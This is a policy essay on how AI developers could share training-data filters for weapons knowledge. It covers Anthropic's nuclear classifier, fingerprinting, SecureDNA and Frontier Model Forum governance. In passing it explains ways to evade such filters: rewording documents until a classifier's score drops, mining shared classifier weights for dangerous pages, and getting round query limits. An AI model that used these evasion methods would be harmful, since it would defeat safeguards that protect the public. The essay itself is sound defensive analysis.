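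The classifier did produce false positives when Anthropic used it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own testing team, who were deliberately sending worrying prompts and did not know it was running.

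Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the AI industry, told *Wired* in 2025 that the exercise proved little. She argued that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any could not show that NNSA's questions were thorough. She said a classifier based on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate.

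Her point about the tests of Claude is sound, but it is a weaker objection to the classifier. A question can be worrying even if Claude cannot answer it, and the people who chose the indicators had access to classified knowledge. However, outsiders cannot see the indicators, so they cannot tell whether these go beyond common knowledge.

The method could also work for training filters. Experts would supply written criteria and check the results, the developer would supply artificial examples, and neither side would have to show the other its real material. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

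### Why text resists fingerprints

Software can recognise copies of a text, much as it recognises copies of a picture. A common method splits each text into overlapping sequences of a few words and counts how many sequences two texts have in common. If A and B are the sets of sequences in the two texts, their overlap is

J(A, B) = (number of sequences in both) / (number of different sequences in either).

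Identical texts have an overlap of 1, and texts with no sequence in common have an overlap of 0. Software can hash each sequence and compare short numbers instead of words.

The cooking instruction "Fry the onions gently in butter until they are soft and golden" has 12 words, which give ten three-word sequences, from "fry the onions" and "the onions gently" to "soft and golden". The table compares it with three other instructions.

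| Instruction | Sequences shared with the original | Different sequences in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit: "Fry the onions gently in butter until they are soft and brown." | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase: "Melt some butter, add the onions and cook over a low heat until golden and tender." | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Another dish: "Toast the almonds in butter until they are golden and fragrant." | 3 | 16 | 0.19 |

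A program that requires an overlap of at least 0.8 catches the light edit. A cook would do the same thing with the paraphrase as with the original, but no useful threshold catches the paraphrase. The almond text overlaps more with the original, so any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also flag the almond text. Comparing single words doesn't help, because it raises the paraphrase's overlap to 0.29 but the almond text's to 0.53.

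These fingerprints are still useful for removing repeated web pages from training data or finding a famous manifesto that people repost word for word. Weapons knowledge is harder to match because it appears in many forms. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained only on scientific papers would miss the same knowledge in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They had a language model rewrite each relevant paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and trained the classifier on those versions too. A hash list would need a separate entry for every version, and anyone with a language model can produce another in seconds.

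A program can also convert a passage into a long series of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. A paraphrase has a similar embedding, so this kind of fingerprint would produce a match in the onion example. But attackers may be able to recover the text from an embedding, whereas they have recovered only rough shapes from image hashes. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University recovered 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings.

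Even a filter that recognized every paraphrase would have trouble with knowledge spread over several documents. One web page might list the ingredients for bread, another might explain how long dough should rise, and a third might give oven temperatures. None is a complete recipe, but a person who has read all three can bake the bread, and a model trained on all three may be able to explain how. A filter that checks one document at a time can prevent this only by removing pages that are harmless by themselves and useful for other things.

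### What each part would give away

A developer could share a filter in at least six forms, which differ in how much they help other developers and how much they reveal.

| What the developer shares | What it catches | What it reveals | How the owner updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document hashes | Exact or lightly edited copies of listed documents | Which public documents are on the list, to anyone who hashes them and compares | Adds or deletes single entries |
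| A term list | Documents that use the listed terms, in the languages the list covers | What specialists consider worrying | Edits single terms |
| Classifier weights | New and reworded documents similar to the training examples | Nothing readable, but recipients can use the classifier to search for dangerous text | Retrains the classifier and replaces every copy |
| A hosted query service | Whatever the classifier or list behind it catches | Answers about documents the user submits, and usually the documents themselves to the operator | Changes one central copy |
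| A synthetic test set | Nothing directly, but it shows what a filter misses | The kinds of text that filters look for, and real knowledge if the examples are accurate | Generates and checks new examples |
| Written criteria | Nothing until a developer applies them | The categories of concern | Publishes a new version |

Document hashes would be the easiest of these to share, but they are a poor choice. Anyone with the list could identify the public documents on it by downloading a large collection of web pages, hashing each one and checking for matches. At 100,000 documents a second, a computer could go through the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' web collection in just over an hour. Documents that are not public would be safe from this kind of guessing, but listing them would not help other developers, because they would not turn up in those developers' web data.

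The owner could hide the dangerous documents among harmless ones, as LAION did when it deleted millions of extra links. Every developer that used the list would then lose the harmless documents too.

A term list is less affected by rewording, because a lecture and a scientific paper about the same technique usually call it by the same name. Outsiders can also read and dispute each entry. How much the list reveals depends on where the terms come from. O'Brien and colleagues extracted theirs from published papers and printed a random sample of 100, most of which look like ordinary laboratory vocabulary. A short list written by a weapons specialist would reveal much more, because it would contain only the terms that matter. The WMDP team did not release the keyword list it had used to sort its own papers.

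A developer that already has a good classifier may gain little from a list. Chen and colleagues added a list of worrying names to their classifier and found no consistent improvement. A list is probably most useful for saving computing, by narrowing down which documents a classifier needs to check.

Classifier weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would help other developers the most. A recipient could filter its data on its own computers and choose its own cut-off. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 2% of the documents in a specialised collection at a cut-off of 0.5 and about 5% at 0.0105. Recipients could also adapt a classifier to new methods, such as removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this method reduced unwanted capabilities as much as removing whole documents, with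 less damage to useful ones, and that the advantage over unfiltered training grew as the models received more computing power. A hash of a whole document cannot support token-level filtering because it does not identify the problematic passage.

The same qualities make the weights risky. Someone with a copy could use it to find dangerous pages, or to reword a document until its score fell below the cut-off. The owner could not detect this or take the copy back. A corrected version would help only the developers who installed it.

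A hosted service avoids some of these problems because the classifier stays on its owner's computers. Other developers send documents and get answers, and the owner can correct an error for everyone at once. But the service could be too slow. A default limit of five queries a second slowed the Stanford search of LAION-5B, and at that rate, checking 410 million documents would take 2.6 years. A developer could cut this to about 80 days by first applying a term list on its own computers and sending only the 8.42% of documents that the list flagged.

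The owner could allow faster queries, but it would then have trouble recognising misuse. Many online services notice when somebody is copying their data because that person sends far more queries than an ordinary customer. But an AI developer checking its training data has to submit hundreds of millions of web pages, and so does somebody using the service to find the dangerous ones, so the owner would have to rely on knowing who its customers were.

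The service could at least answer yes or no instead of giving a score. With a strict cut-off, most of the rejected documents would probably be harmless, so someone searching for weapons knowledge would get a large unsorted pile. They could still sort it with other software, but that would take more work than using a ranked list.

Synthetic test sets are safer to share if their examples contain no real weapons knowledge. A developer can use them to find out what its own filter misses without adopting anyone else's. But Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier and found that a filter can do well on synthetic examples and badly on real documents.

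In that comparison, a large Claude model following written instructions scored 0.96 out of 1 on the artificial documents, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers ran the small model first and had the large one check its results. Models trained on text filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspected that real web pages differed too much from their artificial ones. The small model worked well as a filter on its own.

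Their result also suggests a risk in sharing only written criteria. The large model had the criteria in its instructions, and the researchers thought it did worse because harm is hard to define in a short prompt, while a trained classifier can learn from examples. Two developers with the same criteria might therefore build filters that remove quite different documents. Criteria would be more useful with a test set and an expert to check borderline results, which is roughly what NNSA gave Anthropic.

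### A hidden list that others can query

DNA screening is a closer precedent for letting others use a list without revealing it. Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers or make it on benchtop machines, and some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. Manufacturers need to check orders against a list of hazards, but publishing the list could draw attention to new threats. Customers also don't want to reveal their sequences, which may be trade secrets.

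*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free screening system designed to keep both the list and the orders secret. The supplier's software splits each order into short overlapping pieces, such as stretches of 30 or 42 DNA letters, and checks whether any are on the list. Ordinary hashes would not stop someone from working out such short pieces by guessing.

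SecureDNA therefore computes its hashes with a secret key, which it keeps on separate servers. The supplier needs a server's help to hash each piece, and the cryptography lets the server give this help without seeing the piece. Suppose that a piece corresponds to the number 2 and the secret key is 5, so its hash is 2⁵ = 32. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The supplier chooses a random number, say 3, and sends the server 2³ = 8.
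2. The server applies its key and returns 8⁵ = 32,768.
3. The supplier undoes its own step by taking the cube root, which gives 32.
4. The supplier sends 32 to the hazard database, which holds only hashes and reports whether it has a match.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secrets. The real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which working them out would take impossibly long.

Someone who stole the key could test guesses without limit, so SecureDNA divides it among several servers, using the same mathematics as Apple's photo vouchers. In the designers' example, computing a hash requires at least three of the five servers. The system regularly replaces each server's share of the key, so an attacker would have to break into three servers between replacements.

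Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real orders containing 67 million DNA letters. It would have refused 0.41% of the sequences. Each of these closely resembled the listed hazard it matched, so none was a random false match. Laboratories with permission to work on a dangerous organism can attach a digital certificate to an order, and the system then lets the order through.

The system finds only exact matches, so changing one letter would normally hide a piece. The designers therefore calculate in advance many variants that would probably still work biologically and add them to the list. They also remove from the list any piece that occurs in harmless organisms. They expect AI tools for designing proteins to eventually produce too many working variants to list.

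Screening software that looks for similar sequences has run into the same difficulty. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four programs on fragments of hazardous sequences that AI had reformulated. All four had recently been updated to handle AI-designed sequences. Two reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 letters, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Regular updates can therefore keep such software useful for now, but Horvitz also urges work on other approaches.

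A passage of text has many more usable variants than a DNA sequence, because most changes to DNA risk breaking its biological function. If each of ten words in a sentence can be written three ways, the sentence has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions. A computer could list them all, but the list would not include the paraphrase of the onion recipe, which also changes the order of the steps and divides the work differently. A system like SecureDNA could check training data for exact names or phrases, but it could not replace a classifier.

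Knowledge spread over several documents also has a counterpart in DNA orders split among suppliers. In November 2026 the US government began requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders of 50 letters or more. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomed the policy but warned that a buyer could order short pieces from several suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, *China Science Daily*). Each supplier would see only its own part. The policy also leaves out researchers without federal money, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close that gap.

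SecureDNA's secrecy also depends on limiting how many queries each supplier can make. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that SecureDNA's servers could not properly verify who was contacting them, which under some conditions could have let an attacker get around the limits. The cryptography was sound, and SecureDNA fixed the fault in version 1.1.0.

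SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, in part because most known hazards already appear in public documents, though secrecy mattered more for the few newly discovered ones. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and pointed out that the list also shows which variants the system would catch. Much the same is true of a text filter. Most of what it looks for is somewhere on the web, but a list of the important parts saves a searcher time and shows what the filter would miss.

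Query limits would protect a text list less well than they protect SecureDNA's list. An ordinary DNA customer needs only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so it learns almost nothing about the rest of the list. An AI developer has to check nearly every word in its training data. If the service answered for each word separately, the developer would learn every listed term that appears in that data. Answers about whole documents would reveal less, but the developer could still work out many of the terms by comparing the rejected documents.

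The cryptography could still keep a developer's documents private. SecureDNA's servers never see a customer's sequences, and a similar service would let a developer check its documents for listed phrases without showing the documents to a competitor. That would ease worries about competition and copyright that make developers secretive about their training data. But the developer would still have a collection of the documents the filter rejected, and anyone who obtained that collection would not need the list to find hazardous material.

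## Setting rules for a filter shared among AI developers

The leading AI developers already exchange some sensitive information through the Frontier Model Forum, so they could share a weapons filter without founding a new organisation. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement among its members. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three kinds of information covered: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks that get round their safeguards; attempts to break into models or tamper with them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Only the Forum's six members take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

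### What the Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and hacking prompts that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had earlier called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The February update gives examples but no figures, so it is still hard to judge how much the members exchange.

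Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive through it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models and improving safeguards. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. It also wants to distribute tools and other artifacts that are "too sensitive to release publicly".

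A training-data filter would suit that last plan, but the Forum's published accounts of the agreement do not mention one. Members may exchange filters privately. The present agreement does not quite fit filters, because it covers weaknesses, threats and capabilities, and a filter is a defence. But one of the nine permitted uses is the safe development of models, so the members might need to change very little.

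It is also unclear how far Anthropic has carried out its pledge to share its approach to the nuclear classifier through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) links to Anthropic's description of the classifier as an example of a safeguard, but does not report whether other members have received or adopted the method. It also calls the effectiveness of data filtering an open research question. The experts the Forum consulted discussed civilian nuclear sites, where an attacker's main difficulty is obtaining nuclear material, not knowledge. A text filter may therefore achieve less there than in biology.

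Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025. Counting Amazon, which owns Twitch, at least five of the Forum's six members now have a direct connection to GIFCT. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, co-wrote the 2021 paper arguing for broader criteria for GIFCT's database. These companies should therefore know the database's weaknesses well, although nothing suggests that they have used GIFCT to share weapons filters.

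*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan for another industry body, which would open by early 2027. It would be based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are undecided.

### Seven rules

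Nobody seems to have published a set of rules for running a shared training filter. Most of the rules in the table are inferred from the hash databases.

| Question | Possible rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change the filter? | A central team, with a second reviewer for each change | Inference from the IWF |
| Who gets access? | Vetted developers that accept limits on use | The Forum's agreement; different levels of access are an inference |
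| What must a member do after a match? | Nothing, but it publishes how it used the filter | Inference from GIFCT |
| Where do error reports go? | To the central team, which must answer by a deadline | Inference from GIFCT and Meta |
| Who audits? | Outside experts who can read the removed text | Inference from NCMEC; the planned standards body would certify auditors |
| How long does source material last? | As long as anyone uses a filter built from it | Inference from GIFCT |
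| What may governments ask for? | They may advise and test, but not make changes | Anthropic's work with NNSA; the limits are an inference |

### Changing the filter

A shared filter needs a team that can overrule a contributor when an entry should be corrected. The IWF is the best model for this, because a separate team checks its assessors' decisions. GIFCT usually leaves corrections to the company that submitted the entry.

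That team could correct some mistakes by deleting one entry, but to correct a classifier it would have to change the labelled examples and retrain the model, which could alter the scores of thousands of other documents. If a company contributes 50 papers on making a toxin, for example, the next version may also reject papers on treating people poisoned by that toxin. Before releasing a new version, the team could run the old and new versions on the same large collection of documents, then ask specialists to read a sample of those on which the two disagree.

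Contributors to an AI filter would be competitors, unlike the child-protection bodies that exchange hashes. A developer could submit examples that make the filter remove useful chemistry from rivals' training data, without using the filter on its own data. Reviewers could guard against this by judging each example without knowing who sent it, while the central team keeps a record of the sender.

### Giving developers access

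GIFCT's vetting and signed agreements make sense for a filter too, as do the Forum's limits on use. But PhotoDNA's leak suggests that giving every member a copy of the classifier would be risky.

The central team could give developers different levels of access. It could share written criteria and harmless test examples with almost anyone, let vetted developers query a hosted service, and reserve copies of the classifier for companies that already protect their own models well against theft. Such a company can probably protect a small classifier too.

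### Acting on a match

GIFCT lets each member decide what to do about a match. The case for letting each AI developer decide is even stronger for weapons-related text, because most of it is lawful and much of it is useful to science. Biologists who agree on every fact about a paper can still disagree about whether to train a model on it.

The right decision also depends on the model. Let p be the chance that a document would help someone to cause serious harm, H the size of that harm, g the share of misuse that the developer's other safeguards would stop, and B the benefit of keeping the document. The developer should remove it if

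p × H × (1 − g) > B.

Suppose B is one hundredth of H. A developer that releases its model's weights should assume that people can remove the other safeguards, so g is close to 0 and the developer should filter out documents with a p above 1%. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers and stops 90% of misuse there, its cut-off is 10%. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the example shows why a single compulsory cut-off would be wrong for some members.

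Amazon's million mistaken reports show the risk of treating every match as an incident. Someone who writes a virology paper has usually done nothing wrong, and a match in training data is no reason to report anyone. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if taking part can create a legal duty to report.

If use of the filter is voluntary, a developer could join for the good publicity and filter nothing. GIFCT's members can do much the same with hashes. Membership could reasonably require developers to publish, for each new model, the version of the filter they used, the cut-off they set, and the share of the text they removed.

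### Finding errors nobody complains about

Meta received appeals over the Colombian police cartoon, though it was slow to act on them. Authors don't appeal when a filter removes their documents from training data, because the documents stay online and the authors never learn of the decision. A doctor who gets a poor answer about treating botulism also cannot tell whether a filter removed the relevant papers or the model learned little from them.

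Someone therefore has to look for these errors. The general tests that O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used can easily miss damage to one small field. If one question in 500 concerns bacterial toxins, and filtering cuts a model's accuracy on those questions from 80% to 40%, its overall score falls by only

(0.80 − 0.40) / 500 = 0.0008,

or 0.08 percentage points. Toxicologists would notice the difference at once if they had their own test. The central team could commission such tests from the fields closest to the filter's targets, and let scientists ask whether a particular paper passes. It would have to limit those queries, or someone could use them to explore what the filter misses.

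Each complaint about the filter should automatically send the document to a second reviewer and set a deadline for the team's decision. Collecting complaints is not enough, as GIFCT's little-used feedback shows.

### Auditing the filter

NCMEC's audit is a better precedent than the Global Network Initiative's because NCMEC's auditors could see the original files. Auditors of a shared filter should be able to choose their own samples and publish the results without the members' permission.

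Wrong removals are fairly easy to measure. Most of the removed text is legal to read, so any qualified scientist can check it, whereas few people are allowed to look at abuse images. Auditors can also use a small sample, because mistakes are likely to be common. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find that 300 were harmless, the true share of harmless removals is probably within three percentage points of 30%.

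Missed documents are much harder to measure. If one in 100,000 of the documents left after filtering is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. Auditors could instead take documents that experts already consider dangerous, mix them into ordinary text, and count how many the filter catches. These test documents should include real papers, since artificial ones misled Chen and colleagues.

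Developers could also test one another's filters. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) recommends joint safety testing of models because it can reveal blind spots unique to one company. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Auditors certified by the planned standards body could check the filters too, but the developers are founding that body, so the auditors' independence would depend largely on who chooses and pays them.

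### Keeping the source material

The team running a weapons filter could avoid GIFCT's problem with deleted originals, because it may legally keep most of its examples, subject to copyright and privacy law. It should keep them for as long as anyone uses a classifier trained on them, since it would need them to correct the classifier.

Storing together the documents that a filter removes from each developer's data would create the collection that a weapon-maker wants. A developer could instead record each document's location in its original web archive, with the filter's score, and restrict access to the record. It would need to keep the full text only of the audit sample, and only until the audit ends. The record would still be sensitive, as LAION found when it had to delete links without publishing a list of them.

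### Government expertise and government pressure

Developers need government help to build good filters for some weapons. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's nuclear workshops described classified information as a serious obstacle, because companies have trouble designing tests for realistic threats they cannot see. But the Forum thinks nuclear specialists can describe credible threats without revealing sensitive details. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did roughly this for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

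The same government has great power over the companies it advises. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that in 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, and that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Both cases concerned the release of models, not their training data, and there were serious reasons to worry about the models' hacking abilities. But a company that depends on officials' goodwill to release its next model will find it hard to refuse when those officials suggest removing some documents from its training data.

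Requests to add material to a shared filter could extend well beyond weapons. Developers can train a classifier to remove accounts of a massacre as easily as instructions for growing a virus. People may notice when a platform deletes a post, but if a model gives no information about an event, they can't tell from its answers whether somebody filtered the facts out of its training data or they were never there.

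Apple's promise to use only hashes supplied from at least two jurisdictions suggests one defence. Biologists in two countries could review each proposed change without seeing the other group's decision. This would be difficult for nuclear criteria that only one government's experts may fully understand. For those criteria, the founding rules could at least restrict the filter to named types of weapon, and the central team could record every official request and let auditors read the record. In GIFCT's database, a member can submit a hash without revealing that an official requested it.

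Government cooperation may also require secrecy. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that companies need to know when information they voluntarily give to agencies might become public. The record could meet both needs by publishing the number of requests and the general subject of each, but not the documents.

### When every model has the same blind spot

If several developers use the same filter, its mistakes will appear in all their models. This is an inference from how filters work, since there seem to be no published measurements of the effect. Suppose six developers build separate filters, each with a 10% chance of missing a particular dangerous technique, and their mistakes are independent.

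| Arrangement | Chance that at least one model learns the technique | Chance that all six do |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate filters | 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% | 0.1⁶ = 0.0001% |
| One shared filter | 10% | 10% |

On these figures, the shared filter is safer against someone who can use any of the six models, because that person needs only one that can provide the technique. The usual argument for diversity works only if having some safe models is enough. That is reasonable for power stations, for example, where the others can keep running after one fails, but much less so for dangerous knowledge.

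Mistakes are easier to discover when developers use separate filters. If five filters reject a document and the sixth accepts it, the developers can find the sixth filter's mistake by comparing results. If all six developers shared that sixth filter, they would all accept the document and have no disagreement to investigate. Separate filters would probably still make some of the same mistakes, since they rely on similar scientific papers and sometimes on similar language models to label those papers.

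Using a shared filter as a minimum is probably better than removing whatever any of the six filters rejects. Each developer would keep its own classifier and compare results on a sample, so experts would need to read only the disagreements. Combining all six filters would almost never miss the technique if their mistakes were independent, but it would also remove more useful research. If each filter wrongly removed a different 2% of useful biology papers at random, the combination would remove about 11%.

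If one developer filters out too much and its model knows too little about vaccines, a researcher can use another company's model. A mistake in a shared filter could remove that alternative, which is a good reason for developers who share one to correct wrong removals faster than a single company would need to.

### Developers outside the Forum

The calculation about six models leaves out every other developer. Just Security points out that the Forum does not include SpaceXAI or any startup. The Forum also lacks open-weight developers such as Moonshot, which filtered out hacking material on its own. If one capable open-weight model contains the knowledge, a weapon-maker can download that model and ignore the filtered ones.

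This limits what a filter shared only among the Forum's members can achieve, but it would still have some use, because the strongest models come from a few companies and people who misuse AI often choose whichever product they already know. Newer developers may also want to filter their data but lack specialists. The Forum's plan to try sharing with outsiders would help them, particularly if they did not have to pay for full membership.

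Some developers will not join. They may distrust a filter run by their largest competitors, or think that openness requires them to publish all their training data. Written criteria and harmless tests would reach more of them than a membership agreement would. Sharing a classifier abroad could also raise legal questions, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export-control and antitrust law.

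### What competition law allows

As Felstead explains, American competition law bans some agreements among rivals outright, such as agreements to fix prices. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to pause the development of dangerous models is a hard case because it restricts what companies produce.

A shared filter looks easier to defend, because each developer can still decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. The risk comes from how the developers share it. If they exchanged samples of their training data, they would learn about one another's products. If they agreed that everyone must use the filter, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output. If they refused the filter to a new competitor, that company could call the refusal a boycott. These points are inferences, since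 no court seems to have considered such a filter.

Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that companies often treat their training data as commercially sensitive. He suggests that competitors sharing sensitive security information should share only what is necessary or go through a third party or government. A filter hosted by the Forum would follow that advice, as long as the Forum's staff did not pass one developer's documents or rejection rates to another.

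Companies' lawyers have been cautious even about narrower cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models. But Meserole testified that antitrust worries had kept members from even discussing how to counter such copying.

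The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance to reduce certain AI risks, including AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill counts software and data as assistance, so the exemption would probably cover sharing a classifier and its training examples. The recipient would need internal controls that limit other uses, and a company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.

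The bill treats an agreement to limit AI training differently from an exchange of tools. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to limit training, and the department could not release the notice to the public. Giving a rival a filter would probably count as assistance, but a pact that required every member to use it might count as a limit on training. This is another reason to let each developer decide whether to use the filter. The government could also ask a court to stop any cooperation likely to increase the covered risks overall, which might matter if a shared filter proved worse than those it replaced.

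The Just Security article supports the bill, but the people who wrote it advised the sponsors' offices. They argue that guidance from federal agencies would not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one such private suit, which accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

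The dispute over slowing AI development has made any antitrust exemption harder to obtain. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. That month the FTC's chair questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", a way to keep out competitors, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Both criticisms concerned limits on development, not shared filters.

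In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but several wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to work within existing law.

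Developers probably do not need to wait for Congress before sharing a filter. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. They could ask the Justice Department to review a detailed proposal. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, too slow for an urgent security threat, but building a filter also takes months.

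The developers could also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law that encourages joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual triple damages. Just Security considers the Act's formal contracts and notifications unsuitable for fast-moving research. These requirements would suit a filter better, since its members would need a written contract anyway. The Act does not protect agreements that restrict output, so the contract should let each developer choose whether to use the filter and how much to remove.
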